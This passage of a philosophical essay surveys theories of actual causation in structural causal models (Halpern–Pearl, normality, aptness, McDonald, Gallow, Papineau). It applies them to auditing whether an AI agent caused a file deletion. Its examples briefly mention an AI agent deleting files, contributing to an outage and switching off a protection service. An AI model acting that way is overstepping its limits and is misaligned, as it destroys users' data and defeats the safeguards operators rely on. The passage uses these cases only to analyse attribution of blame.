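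For Suzy and Billy, the equivalent ordering makes the two throws a joint cause, "which seems inappropriate", as Halpern admits in his 2016 book, in a passage Rosenberg and Glymour quote. He replies that Billy's missing is not so abnormal, which amounts to giving up the assumption. Rosenberg and Glymour argue that ranking causes by their most normal witnesses doesn't help, because the most normal witness, the world in which neither child throws, is a witness for the pair. Halpern also tries comparing sets of contexts instead of single worlds. They reply that this gives the right answer only if Billy probably doesn't throw or is a bad shot. A reliable scheduled job doesn't meet that condition, because it is like a Billy who always throws and never misses.

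The 2005 version works better because the new variables obey their equations in its witness for the agent's command. The job's command still no longer counts as a cause in the refined model, since AC2(a⁺) restricts only the witness world and not the further checks in (b). An investigator using this version can accept the assumption and still distinguish the agent from the job, provided that a night without the job is normal enough.

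For a single event, the guarantees for each version are as follows. "With normality" means with AC2(a⁺) and both conditions on the ordering.

| Version | If the event is a cause | If the event is not a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, without normality | safe if some witness sets other variables only to their actual values; otherwise the verdict may change repeatedly | may change repeatedly |
| 2005, with normality | safe under the same condition; otherwise the event may stop being a cause, and cannot become one again | safe |
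| 2015, without normality | safe | may become a cause, and then stays one |
| 2015, with normality | safe | safe |

### Adding variables until the verdict stabilises

Before these theorems, Halpern and Hitchcock had suggested using the verdict's stability to decide when a model has enough variables. They imagined an infinite series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer should be able to argue against relying on, say, the seventh model. If the verdict stays the same from some model onward, that is a strong reason to accept that model as sufficient. They left the question of when verdicts stay the same for later work.

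In their series, setting the newest variable to 1 turns each model back into the one before it. This works for a background condition, such as an assassin who does nothing, but not for an intermediate step. No fixed value of Y₁ turns M₂ back into M₁, and no fixed value of JD gives L the same equation in the refined server model as in the coarse one. Conservative extensions allow both kinds of addition, so they are closer to what an investigator does.

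The proposal is hard to use as a stopping rule because nobody can examine an infinite series. A verdict that survives three new variables may change with the fourth. If someone extended M₀ with a hundred variables about the colour of the cup, the verdict would stay the same until they added a variable for an assassin. The order of the additions also matters if the investigator can stop at any point. In the bodyguard's case, someone who wants the antidote to count as a cause can stop after adding an Xₙ, and someone who doesn't can stop after adding the matching Yₙ.

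There is a deeper problem with verdicts of "not a cause". Unless normality or some other rule limits the new variables, one addition is enough to overturn any such verdict on an event, provided the outcome is not itself upstream of that event. Take the refined model of the server, in which the job's command is not a cause. Add V = J, for "the job's command appears in the log", and suppose that a monitor restores the files whenever it finds a log entry with no matching command. The equation for the loss becomes

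L = (AD ∨ JD) ∧ ¬(V ∧ ¬J).

As long as V obeys its equation, the second part is always true and L behaves as before, so the extension is conservative. But if we freeze V at its actual value of 1 and remove the job's command, the monitor restores the files. The job's command is now a cause of the loss under the 2015 version, and therefore under the other two. Since this witness freezes V at its actual value, no further conservative extension can reverse the verdict.

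An engineer can answer this by checking the server. If it has no such monitor, planting a false log entry won't bring the files back, and the new equation is wrong. If it has one, the equation is true, and an investigator who still thinks the verdict absurd has to object that a log entry without a command is too abnormal to consider. So stability is informative only if there is already a limit on which variables and witnesses are acceptable, and Halpern and Hitchcock's proposal doesn't supply one.

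The theorems suggest that examining the witness is more practical than waiting for the verdict to settle. If the agent's command has a witness that uses only actual values, and the equations are right, the investigator doesn't need to look for further variables that might clear the agent, only to check whether that witness is normal enough. If the verdict depends on a contingency that didn't happen, such as the job staying silent, the investigator should look for an intermediate step between the event and the outcome, as JD is for the job. If the verdict is "not a cause", it is most useful to look for a condition that was unusual that night.

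In the gang's case, if the court accepts the variables that make the follower's shot a cause under the 2015 version, the defence cannot reverse that result by adding more variables. It has to challenge the prosecutor's variables or argue that the witness is too abnormal.

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of general causal claims has the same problem as the HP definition. It defined causes relative to a set of variables. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off the path between them are held fixed. Suppose Z = X and Y = X − Z. In a model with only X and Y, Y is always 0, so changing X has no effect on it. If we add Z and hold it at 0, Y changes with X, so X counts as a cause. In response to an objection from Michael Strevens, Woodward dropped the reference to a particular set and counted X as a cause if at least one set of variables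 correctly represents it as one.

Halpern, citing Strevens and Frederick Eberhardt, says that adding variables can also have the opposite effect under Woodward's definitions. Strevens concluded that such an account makes causation relative to a person's perspective, but *Interventionism Defended* argues that his reasoning is unsound. It also explains that both sides use "adding variables" to mean describing the same phenomenon in more detail, not changing the phenomenon. Conservative extensions make this idea precise.

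Woodward's remedy works poorly for actual causes under the 2005 version. The job's command is a cause of the loss in the coarse model of the server, whose equations are true, so the job would remain a cause however clear it was from the logs that it had found nothing to delete. Under the 2015 version, the command is not a cause by itself in either the coarse or the refined model, but it would be on a server with the log monitor.

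## Judging whether a model is apt

A verdict's stability means little unless something limits which variables and witnesses are acceptable. Philosophers look for that limit in conditions on an apt model, one suitable for reading off what caused what. McDonald points out that equations can't be apt by themselves. Aptness also depends on what the variables stand for, on the situation, and on the purpose of the model. A reviewer can turn the main proposals into checks:

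| Check | Question for the reviewer | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| truth | Are the actual values right, and do the equations predict interventions correctly? | L = A ∨ J, if the job had no permission to delete the files |
| exclusive values | Can a variable have only one of its values at a time? | one variable for the agent's access, with the values "can read" and "can write" |
| exhaustive values | Does one of the values always apply? | a variable with the values "deletes the files" and "does nothing", if the agent could also have moved them |
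| distinct variables | Can each variable take any of its values, whatever the others are? | separate variables for whether a train is on the left track and on the right track, if there is only one train |
| serious possibilities | Could the alternatives really have happened? | a variable for whether the Queen waters a stranger's plants |
| enough structure | Does the model include the events that separate this case from similar ones? | L = A ∨ J, if the agent's command came first |

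According to McDonald, everyone in this literature accepts the first four checks in the table. Serious possibilities and enough structure are disputed.

A log isn't enough to check the equations, because it can show that both commands went out but not that the job would have deleted the files by itself. To test that, an engineer could replay the night on a copy of the server with the agent's command removed. McDonald makes a similar point about Suzy in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, where "Suzy throws" fits the equation for the window only if her throw was well aimed and hard enough to break it.

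Exclusivity requires that no two values of the same variable can occur together, and distinctness requires that values of different variables can. In the train example, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Separate variables for whether the train takes each track aren't distinct, because one train can't be on both, so Halpern and Hitchcock suggest variables for whether each track is blocked. Without normality, throwing the switch can then count as a cause of the train's arrival, because the train would not have arrived if the right track had been blocked and nobody had thrown the switch. In a model with only the switch and the arrival, it can't be a cause. McDonald adds that the original track variables would be distinct if there could have been a second train, so distinctness depends on which background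 possibilities the modeller allows. Whether a variable's values are exhaustive depends on this too. It isn't obvious whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must cover every visible colour or only those that peppers can have.

The check for serious possibilities is meant to stop absurd omissions from counting as causes. The plants would have lived if the Queen had watered them, so on a simple counterfactual account her failure to water them caused their death. The check avoids this result by not allowing the modeller to include the possibility that she waters them. But somebody has to decide which possibilities are serious, and if that depends on people's interests, then what caused what also partly depends on those interests.

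Halpern and Hitchcock get a similar result from normality. In their example, a hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him. They rank possible worlds, giving lower numbers to more normal ones. The actual world has rank 2. A world where the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, and one where some other doctor treats him has rank 3. So only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause of Billy still being ill the next day.

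### Woodward's criteria

In 2016 James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables based on what helps scientists find and explain causes. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven. Good variables:

1. are well-defined targets for interventions, so it is clear what would happen if someone changed them;
2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
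3. can in principle be changed independently of the others;
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, which roughly means that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything it does not itself affect;
5. allow relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. take part in relationships that remain stable when background conditions change;
7. result in a causal graph that shows the dependencies accurately.

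The third criterion is a practical version of the distinctness check. Total cholesterol fails the second criterion because its effect depends on how one changes it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* observes that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, so better statistics would not resolve it.

A variable can also become ambiguous when someone adds other variables to the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck door that opens only if someone gives it a solid push. A variable with the values "solid push" and "no solid push" is enough to explain whether it opens. If the house also has an alarm that goes off at any push, "no solid push" becomes ambiguous because it covers both a gentle push and no push, so the variable needs three values. Likewise, a reviewer who has approved a variable for the agent's command should recheck it whenever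 someone adds a new outcome.

Rice accepts these criteria for causal models but objects that they don't help scientists who build models for other purposes. That objection matters little to someone investigating what an agent caused. What he calls the "tyranny of availability" is more relevant. He argues that scientists have to choose from the variables for which they have data, measurements and workable techniques. If a server doesn't record which process removed a file, an investigator may be unable to find the value of JD, even if it is essential to the model.

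### Two situations with the same equations

A model can have true equations and well-chosen values and still imply a verdict that most people reject. In the earlier bodyguard example, with a single assassin, the equation is B = A ∨ X, where A stands for the antidote, X for the assassin's not using his poison, and B for the victim's survival. All three variables equal 1.

When two stones hit a window at the same moment, the equation has the same form as in the antidote case, and the actual values are the same. Most people would call each throw a cause of the breakage, but few would call the antidote a cause of the survival. Such cases are called structural isomorphs. A definition of causation that uses only equations and actual values has to treat them alike, so it gets at least one wrong.

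Ned Hall showed that the problem affects safeguards in general. A neighbourhood patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully when it stops a burglar, but not on a night without burglars, even though it would have stopped one. Similarly, a company might credit its monitoring software with protecting files that nothing had threatened.

### Ranking the possibilities

Hitchcock, Hall and Halpern responded by adding information about what is normal. With that information, the antidote does not count as a cause if its witness, a world with poison and no antidote, is less normal than what happened.

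Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this by assigning rank 0 if the coffee contains neither poison nor antidote, 1 if it contains one of them, and 2 if it contains both. They conclude that the antidote is not a cause, but that doesn't follow from these ranks. The actual coffee contains only antidote and the coffee in the witness contains only poison, so both have rank 1. Halpern and Hitchcock's condition allows any witness at least as normal as the actual world, so it allows this one. To get their verdict, they would have to rank poison alone as less normal than antidote alone. That is reasonable, but it shows that a small choice in the ranking can decide whether the antidote counts as a cause.

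Critics object that normality gives the modeller too much freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. They reply that psychology and law restrict which rankings are defensible. People's judgements depend on how often something happens, on morality, on institutional policies and on how things are supposed to function. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department let administrative assistants take pens from its office but forbade professors to. People were more likely to call it a cause when a professor took a pen than when an assistant did.

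These standards can conflict. If an agent often deletes files that company policy forbids it to touch, the deletions are normal by frequency but abnormal by policy. McDonald objects that a complete theory would have to say which norms count and how to weigh them. She also argues that if rules about pens help decide what caused what, causation is not independent of people. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this for actual causation, but hold that the equations still describe objective facts. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that their approach also predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgements are firm. Despite these objections, the idea remains in use. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, bases his rules for tracing causes on a distinction between default states and departures from them.

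### Adding the missing event

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, leave normality out and reject the simple model instead. As McDonald reports, they require a model to have "enough events to capture the essential structure" of the situation. The simple model omits whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Let N stand for this:

N = A ∧ ¬X, B = X ∨ N.

Under the 2005 version, adding this step already stops the antidote from counting as a cause. McDonald gets the same result with an earlier definition by Hitchcock, which rules out the contingency with poison because N would no longer have its actual value.

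McDonald objects that Blanchard and Schaffer don't explain which structure is essential. A modeller might add N only because the first verdict looked wrong. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that they have only a vague idea of what makes a model impoverished, and say that any constraint that captures this idea should serve the same purpose. McDonald proposes one, which she calls Evident Mediation.

She distinguishes two ways in which a new variable can come between a cause and an effect. Suppose only Suzy throws, and a modeller adds a variable for whether her stone hits the window. The window's equation now includes the hit instead of the throw. The new variable fully mediates, and a model can do without it. N only partially mediates between X and B, because N depends on X but both appear in the equation for B. Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event that would partially mediate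 between two of its variables, provided the model would still be accurate with that event added.

Sometimes an outcome depends on an event only if we hold fixed something else that the event influences. We can't hold that thing fixed if the model has no variable for it, whichever definition of causation we use.

McDonald argues that a finite model can satisfy this requirement because it doesn't need a variable for everything that could interfere. For example, a cue ball sinks the eight ball only if nothing blocks it and it doesn't explode or dissolve on the way. If there is nothing around to block the ball, whether something blocks it doesn't depend on whether anyone strikes it, so a variable for blocking wouldn't mediate between the strike and the eight ball's sinking. But if the model already includes a device that could block the ball, it also needs a variable for whether the device does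 so.

Knowing when a model meets the requirement is harder. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the model reproduces our intuitions. But someone whose intuition conflicts with the verdict can always claim that a variable is missing. She answers that this person would have to identify the variable, and that the requirement doesn't refer to intuitions, even if we use them to check it. Her answer may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what causation is, but it is less useful to an investigator who turned to a formal test because people's intuitions about the agent disagreed.

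Evident Mediation also leaves one case unresolved. A bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee. An assassin is obliged to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill the king, so he adds the poison when he sees the antidote go in. The king survives. The equations are X = ¬A, N = A ∧ ¬X and B = X ∨ N. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the king dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, even though his life was in danger only because of the antidote. Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that the definition of causation may need changing. McDonald thinks the antidote may really be a cause, and that we resist saying so because the bodyguard deserves no credit. She concedes that accounts with normality have an advantage for anyone who is sure the antidote isn't a cause.

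The log monitor on the server, which restores files if it finds a log entry without a matching command, creates the same difficulty. The job's command produces a log entry that could lead the monitor to restore the files, but the monitor doesn't restore them because the command matches the entry. The log-entry variable therefore partially mediates between the job's command and the loss. So if the server has such a monitor, Evident Mediation requires the model to include this variable, which makes the job's command a cause of the loss even though the job deleted nothing.

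### The checks applied to the file deletion

Suppose a replay has shown that either command alone would have deleted the files. Then both models of the server have true equations, and the yes-or-no values of each variable are exclusive and exhaustive.

The coarse model, L = A ∨ J, also passes the check for distinct variables. The files could survive both commands if the disk were write-protected, or disappear without either command if the disk failed. The refined model has a problem because its variable AD stands for "the agent's command does the deleting", which can't be true if the agent issued no command. JD has the same fault. A reviewer can repair this by redefining AD as whether the server removes the files under the agent's account, and JD as whether it removes them under the job's. AD can then be 1 when A is 0, because someone else might misuse the agent's credentials. The equations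 and the verdicts stay the same.

Whether the alternatives are serious depends on the server's history. The 2015 witness for the agent's command requires the job's command to fail, so a strict reviewer could reject that witness if the logs contain no such failure.

Suppose the job is so reliable that the modeller treats its command as part of the background and drops J. Evident Mediation still requires JD. With JD = ¬A and L = A ∨ JD, holding JD at 0 makes the agent's command a cause under the 2015 version. McDonald gives the same treatment to a similar case, in which Billy would have thrown only if Suzy hadn't.

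The check for structure decides between the coarse and the refined model. If we add JD to the coarse model, the equations become JD = J ∧ ¬A and L = A ∨ JD. A appears in both equations, so JD partially mediates between A and L, and the coarse model is not apt if the agent's command came first. AD fully mediates, so it is optional. Evident Mediation therefore supports the verdict that the agent's command was a cause of the loss and the job's command was not.

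The remedy may also help when the two commands delete the files jointly and a modeller favours one side by adding a variable only for "the job alone deletes the files". If that counts as an event, it partially mediates between A and L, but the model would then have to include "the agent alone deletes the files" and "both delete them together" for the same reason. The remedy works only if all three count as events, which a critic could dispute.

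The checks don't determine which variables to start with. If the Amazon outage needed both the loose access controls and Kiro's decision, a model that includes only one of them can still have true equations and distinct variables. Leaving out the other factor doesn't count as omitting a partially mediating event, because neither factor depends on the other. Two such models can therefore pass all the checks but give different causes for the outage.

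### Whether two auditors would agree

McDonald raises the possibility that aptness has no strict conditions, only rules of thumb with exceptions, which would make judging it "more of an art than a science". She thinks it is too early to accept this. Explanations can reasonably depend on what people want to know, but if choosing a model always takes creative judgement, it is harder to maintain that causation is independent of us, or that we can find out what it is.

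Two competent auditors of an AI agent might examine the same logs and reach different verdicts. Both can replay the session to test the equations. They can also test a proposed variable such as JD by blocking the job's deletion on a copy of the server and then removing the agent's command. If the files survive only without the command, the command still matters with JD held fixed. But the auditors can only test variables that at least one of them has thought of.

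Auditors must use judgement to choose the starting variables, the serious alternatives and any normality ordering, and they could record these choices before they calculate a verdict. Legal standards can settle some of these judgements in advance, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's example of seat belts. If a belt below the standard breaks in a fatal crash, a court can judge it a cause of the death, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the accident. A standard for AI agents could similarly specify which permissions and safeguards every model must include, and which departures from policy count as abnormal. Auditors who followed it would agree more often, though they could still miss a cause that the standard left out.

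## What to conclude when apt models disagree

Suppose two auditors each submit an apt model of the same incident, and the agent's action is a cause in one model but not in the other. They could conclude that each verdict is true relative to its model and there is nothing further to discover. Or they could insist that the action either was a cause or was not, and look for a rule for deriving the answer from the models. On an intermediate view, causation doesn't depend on what anyone thinks but does depend on which background possibilities are relevant.

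### Relativity as a virtue

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the dispute to which model is better. They add that people already argue this way, both informally and in court.

The best reason to agree with Halpern and Pearl is that evidence can often settle an argument about models. Two administrators who disagree about whether the scheduled job caused the loss of the files may get nowhere if they discuss only the word "cause". If they compare models, they find that one model has a variable for whether the job deleted anything, which they can check in the log. A model also commits its author to a list of events, whereas authors in the philosophical literature, as Halpern and Pearl remark, can introduce new events as they go along.

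Giving up structural equations doesn't remove the relativity, since the definition by Halpern and Pass still depends on a chosen set of formulas.

But the view doesn't settle the disagreement between people who have compared their models and found nothing wrong with either. In the case of the gang leader and his follower, the prosecution and the defence can agree on everything that happened and still need a verdict on the follower's shot.

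### Some apt model or every apt model

One rule counts an event as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. A stricter rule requires it to be a cause in every apt model that has variables for both the event and the outcome. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, describes the first rule as standard and Ned Hall's use of the second as a notable exception. She thinks either can work in principle, because the choice only settles what a theory of aptness has to exclude. Under the first rule, it has to exclude any model that would make an irrelevant event a cause, and under the second, any model that would stop a real cause from counting.

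The rules also differ in how hard they are to apply. Gallow (2018) points out in *Causation, Production, and Dependence* that the "some" rule makes it easy to show that an event was a cause but hard to show that it wasn't, because that requires checking every correct model. The "all" rule reverses the difficulty.

Suppose that the coarse and refined models are the only apt models of the file deletion.

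| Version | Rule | Agent's command | Job's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | some | cause | cause |
| 2005 | all | cause | not a cause |
| 2015 | some | cause | not a cause by itself, but part of a joint cause |
| 2015 | all | not a cause by itself, but at least part of one | neither a cause nor part of one |

Under the 2005 version, "all" gives the verdicts most people would expect, while "some" counts the job as a cause of the deletion of files it never touched. Under the 2015 version, "some" does better, as long as being part of a joint cause doesn't count as being a cause, because a single event that is a cause in one model remains a cause in every conservative extension of that model. A positive verdict under the 2005 version may only mean that a variable is missing. In the bodyguard's series, the verdict alternates forever as we add assassins, so the antidote is a cause according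 to "some" but not according to "all".

If the coarse model isn't apt because it omits an event that McDonald's Evident Mediation requires, the two rules agree about both commands, so the choice of rule matters most where the theory of aptness is weakest.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defends a narrower version of the "some" rule. An event X is a cause of Y if Y counterfactually depends on X in some structural simplification of the true model, given the values the variables actually had. The argument is that claims of actual causation are useful for learning a causal model, so such a claim should be the weakest statement about dependence that can still refute a learner's weakest hypothesis. In the story of Suzy and Billy, Billy's throw isn't a cause, because it isn't upstream of the shattering in any of the simplified models. But the rule requires one true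 model to simplify, and McDonald gives reasons to doubt that there is one.

### What the modeller holds fixed

An apt model must at least be accurate, which means its equations are true and its variables are exclusive, exhaustive and distinct. McDonald argues that the same model of the same situation can be accurate or inaccurate depending on what else could have been different.

In her first example, a single switch controls two lamps. Flipping it up lights lamp 1, and flipping it down lights lamp 2. There is only enough copper wire to close one circuit at a time. If we take the amount of wire as given, the lamps can't both be on, so "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" must be values of a single variable. If we allow that there could have been more wire, both lamps could have been on, so the modeller must use two variables. The rules for choosing variables therefore require different models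 of the same lamps, depending on whether we treat the amount of wire as fixed.

Equations can also be true or false in this relative way. A pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet chip. Let X be 1 if the chip is red and Y be 1 if Alice pecks, with Y = X. In the yard, any red chip would be scarlet, so the equation is true. If the chip could have been any colour, the equation is false, because Alice would have ignored a crimson chip. With the factory's output held fixed, the "some" rule counts the chip's being red as a cause of the peck. McDonald finds this at least highly misleading, since being red had this effect only because the factory happens to make no other shade of red.

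In her third example, the Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, and biscuits are available only during those same fifteen minutes, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away, so he can't do both. A variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is then accurate, and eating biscuits is a cause of the wilting. If the biscuits give him a stomach ache, then by the same reasoning, his failure to water the plant is a cause of the ache.

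Apt models could easily disagree about an AI agent. Suppose an agent is allowed to run only one command an hour, and it answers a customer's query instead of making a backup. The disk then fails. In a model that holds the limit fixed, answering the query was a cause of the data loss. In a model where the operator could have raised the limit, the agent could have done both, so only the missing backup was a cause.

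McDonald uses the term "modal profile" for the background possibilities that a modeller allows. A modeller can specify this profile by listing the facts held fixed. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald adds that the problem affects any theory that explains actual causation by counterfactual dependence or general causal relations, not only theories that use causal models.

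### Whether a complete model would help

A realist might reply that the relativity comes from using small models, and that a complete model, covering every way things could have gone, would be accurate without qualification. McDonald gives two arguments against this reply.

One uses a device taken from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger. A cylinder of gas sits in a water bath that keeps the gas at a constant temperature. A piston on top carries a weight and can be locked in one of three positions or left free to move.

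| | Piston locked | Piston free |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature depends on | the water bath | the water bath |
| Volume depends on | the piston's position | pressure and temperature |
| Pressure depends on | temperature and volume | the weight |
| The piston's position depends on | where someone locked it | volume |

Volume helps determine pressure when the piston is locked, but pressure helps determine volume when the piston is free. Unlocking the piston therefore changes the equations themselves, not just the values of some variables, so McDonald concludes that no single model can represent both possibilities.

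This depends on McDonald's restriction to models without circular dependence. One could write a single set of equations with the lock as a switch, in which pressure and volume each appear in the other's equation. These equations would still have exactly one solution for either setting of the lock. She grants for the sake of argument that some other representation of all the possibilities might exist, and her second argument applies to that too.

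If models may include any physical possibility, almost everything is a direct cause of almost every later event it could have affected. McDonald's example is a car parked in a suburb of Seattle on 21 May 1932. The car might instead have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to kill the first person with COVID-19 before the virus spread. This is absurdly unlikely, but McDonald takes it to be consistent with our best physical theories. If a model includes this possibility, the parked car counts as a direct cause of the pandemic.

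So we have to exclude some possibilities, and a realist may want to keep all and only the serious ones. This would solve the palace case, since the Prince's doing both is surely a serious possibility. But McDonald objects that neither likelihood nor normality provides a single measure of seriousness. For example, how likely an event is depends on what we compare it with. A measure that includes people's norms also makes causation depend on people, which is her objection to normality orderings. But a measure that leaves those norms out will often disagree with people's judgements.

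### Relative but not up to us

McDonald concludes that causation is a relation between three things: a cause, an effect and a modal profile. On this view, the Prince's eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout of the palace, but not given that he could have both eaten biscuits and watered the plant. The question of which verdict is correct is incomplete unless it specifies a profile.

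McDonald separates realism from objectivity, though the two often go together. Realism is the view that the answers to causal questions don't depend on minds or language, and objectivity is the view that there is one determinate answer. She keeps realism, because once the profile is fixed it isn't up to us what causes what, but she gives up objectivity, because no profile is uniquely correct. We still have practical reasons to prefer some profiles. People like causal claims that hold in many situations, and a claim that depends on the opening hours of a greenhouse is useful only to someone who keeps track of them. She explains the influence of norms in the same way, as a preference for some profiles over others.

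This relativity is narrower than Halpern and Pearl's. Under the "some" rule, causation isn't relative to a choice of variables, because one suitable choice is enough to establish it. A profile doesn't settle every disagreement between models. The coarse and refined models of the file deletion can both be accurate given the same background facts, so McDonald needs her separate requirement of Evident Mediation to choose between them.

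The profile does affect whether the agent's command counts as a cause by itself, though, because the command's witness under the 2015 version requires the job to fail. An investigator who holds the job's reliability fixed has to rule out that failure, and can conclude only that the two commands are a joint cause. An investigator who allows that the job could have failed can call the agent's command a cause by itself.

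### Removing variables that make no difference

Gallow wants a model-invariant theory, meaning one that gives the same verdict in every correct model that contains the cause and the effect. An investigator could then rely on any one of these models. This requires a test for which variables a correct model can omit, and Gallow gives one for each kind of variable.

According to Gallow's two principles, a correct model remains correct when we remove an inessential exogenous or endogenous variable. An exogenous variable is inessential if we can replace it with its actual value and every remaining endogenous variable can still take each of its values under some setting of the variables in its equation. An endogenous variable is inessential if it has exactly one direct cause and at most one direct effect, the direct cause doesn't also affect that effect directly, and the remaining equations still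 pass the same test after we substitute the variable's equation into them.

The file deletion has the structure of his main example of preemption. A and J are exogenous here, though in Gallow's theory exogenous variables can be causes:

AD = A, JD = J ∧ ¬A, L = AD ∨ JD.

J is inessential. With J replaced by its actual value, 1, the second equation becomes JD = ¬A, and JD can still be 0 or 1. A is essential, because replacing it with 1 would leave JD stuck at 0. Once J is gone, JD depends only on A and affects only L, so it is inessential too. Removing it leaves

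AD = A, L = AD ∨ ¬A.

The disagreement between the two models is a problem for the HP definition. In the original model, the agent's command is a cause under both the 2005 and 2015 versions. In the reduced model, it isn't a cause under either, because the model no longer has a variable for the job's deletion that we could hold at 0.

Gallow avoids the problem by looking at one equation at a time. In L = AD ∨ JD, L changes if AD changes from 1 to 0 while JD stays at its actual value of 0. He calls this local dependence. It ignores that the job would have acted if the agent hadn't, which would matter only if we traced the change through the whole model. AD also depends locally on A. Both steps remain in the reduced model, so the agent's command is a cause in both models. The job's command is not a cause, because JD doesn't depend on J when A = 1.

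On this view, the coarse model L = A ∨ J is incorrect. As long as J is in the model, JD has two direct causes and is therefore essential. Gallow says that a model like the coarse one falsely represents the two candidate causes as working along separate paths. If he is right, the auditor who submitted the coarse model made a mistake, and there is no disagreement between correct models to resolve.

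### Causation as the transmission of deviant behaviour

Local dependence alone would count too many things as causes, so Gallow also distinguishes default values, which things keep unless something acts on them, from deviant ones. One event produces another if a chain of variables links them, every variable in the chain has a deviant value, and each value depends locally on the one before. For example, the agent's unusual command makes the server delete files, and the files disappear.

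Production matches the causal claims that people dispute least, but it isn't model-invariant. Suppose a protection service would have blocked a user's delete command, and an agent switches the service off. Let C be 1 if the agent does this, D be 1 if the service blocks the deletion, and L be 1 if the files are lost. With the background variables removed, D = ¬C and L = ¬D. D is 0, its default value, so the chain from C to L is broken, and in this model the agent didn't produce the loss. But D is inessential, and removing it leaves the model L = C, in which the agent did produce the loss.

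Gallow therefore weakens production until this kind of detail no longer matters. Steps in the middle of a path may have default values, but the path must meet three conditions:

- Each step must explain the next one in the relevant respect. If a dog bites a man's right hand and he hails a taxi with his left, the bite explains why he used his left hand, not why he hailed a taxi, so the bite didn't cause the taxi to stop.
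- The first and last events must be deviant. Smoking gave Chris cancer, which led to chemotherapy, which saved him, but his survival is a default state, so the smoking didn't cause it.
- If a variable on the path also affects a later one by another active route, both must have deviant values. Otherwise the variable might only redirect a process that would have led to the same result anyway.

If the value at either end of a step is a default, the dependence must hold in the whole model, not just locally. Gallow proves that removing inessential variables does not affect the resulting relation, which he calls productive causation. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory, consider a 2021 version of Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own.

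### Whether defaults bring the relativity back

Gallow acknowledges that a theory like his is incomplete until someone says independently which values are default. He sets the question aside by working with diagrams of simple neurons, which stay dormant unless stimulated, but someone investigating a real server can't avoid it this way.

Suppose the lost files were in a folder that the job empties every night. One administrator treats the files' presence as the default, so their loss is deviant and the agent's command caused it. Another treats an empty folder as the default in the morning, so the loss is a default value and no causal path can end there. The loss also doesn't depend on the agent's command in the model as a whole, since the job would have deleted the files anyway. For the second administrator, the agent's command therefore isn't a cause, though both accept the same variables,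 equations and facts.

Gallow suggests that defaults may depend on what we take for granted. If we take for granted that someone has poisoned your food, your death may be the default, which is what happens if nothing intervenes. Otherwise, your death is a departure from the default. This is close to making causation relative to a modal profile. Defaults can also depend on norms. Suppose Bob promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Another neighbour, Carlos, promised nothing and didn't water it either. If breaking a promise is deviant, Bob's omission is a productive cause of the plant's death and Carlos's isn't. Most people would say the same, but this conclusion depends on a rule about promises.

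It can also be unclear which models are correct. If the agent's and the job's commands had arrived at the same instant, L = A ∨ J would be the natural model, and Gallow's theory would count the two commands as a joint cause. He is inclined to say that neither would then be a cause individually, but lets readers decide otherwise. A modeller could instead use the variable JO, for "the job alone deletes the files", which gives JO = J ∧ ¬A and L = A ∨ JO. The theory then makes the agent's command a cause by itself. The proof doesn't rule out this change of verdict, because JO isn't inessential. Gallow gives each neuron in his diagrams its own variable and assumes that models built this way are correct, but a server doesn't come with a list of variables to use.

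Gallow's account of what makes an equation correct also reintroduces some relativity. *A Theory of Structural Determination* holds that some variables determine another if, within a certain region of modal space, their values are sufficient for its value. For instance, the force a person exerts on a digital scale determines the number on the display only if the scale is properly zeroed and nothing else is on it. If a dead five-pound rat is also on the scale, a different equation applies.

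### Grounding the equations in laws

In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) defends realism by starting from general causation. He wants to explain why researchers can infer causes from correlations. He proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose exogenous terms are probabilistically independent. These terms stand for all the fine detail that the named variables leave out.

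In his example, weight W and anxiety N both affect blood pressure H:

W = e_W, N = e_N, H = aW + bN + e_H.

As plain algebra, these equations don't say what causes what. We could solve them for W, which makes weight appear to depend on blood pressure:

W = H/a − (bN + e_H)/a.

If we start from H, its exogenous term is now a·e_W + b·e_N + e_H, and the term left over for W is −(b·e_N + e_H)/a. Both contain e_N and e_H, so they aren't independent, and this ordering fails the test. The direction of causation therefore depends on facts about probability, not on how people write the equations.

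Papineau's requirement also limits the choice of variables. Suppose A and D vary independently. Hall's substituted variable, which records whether A and D agree, is then independent of D only if A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In all other cases, the requirement rules out the substituted model. Papineau thinks further requirements can rule out contrived systems that pass, for example that their equations be genuine laws and fit into a larger system.

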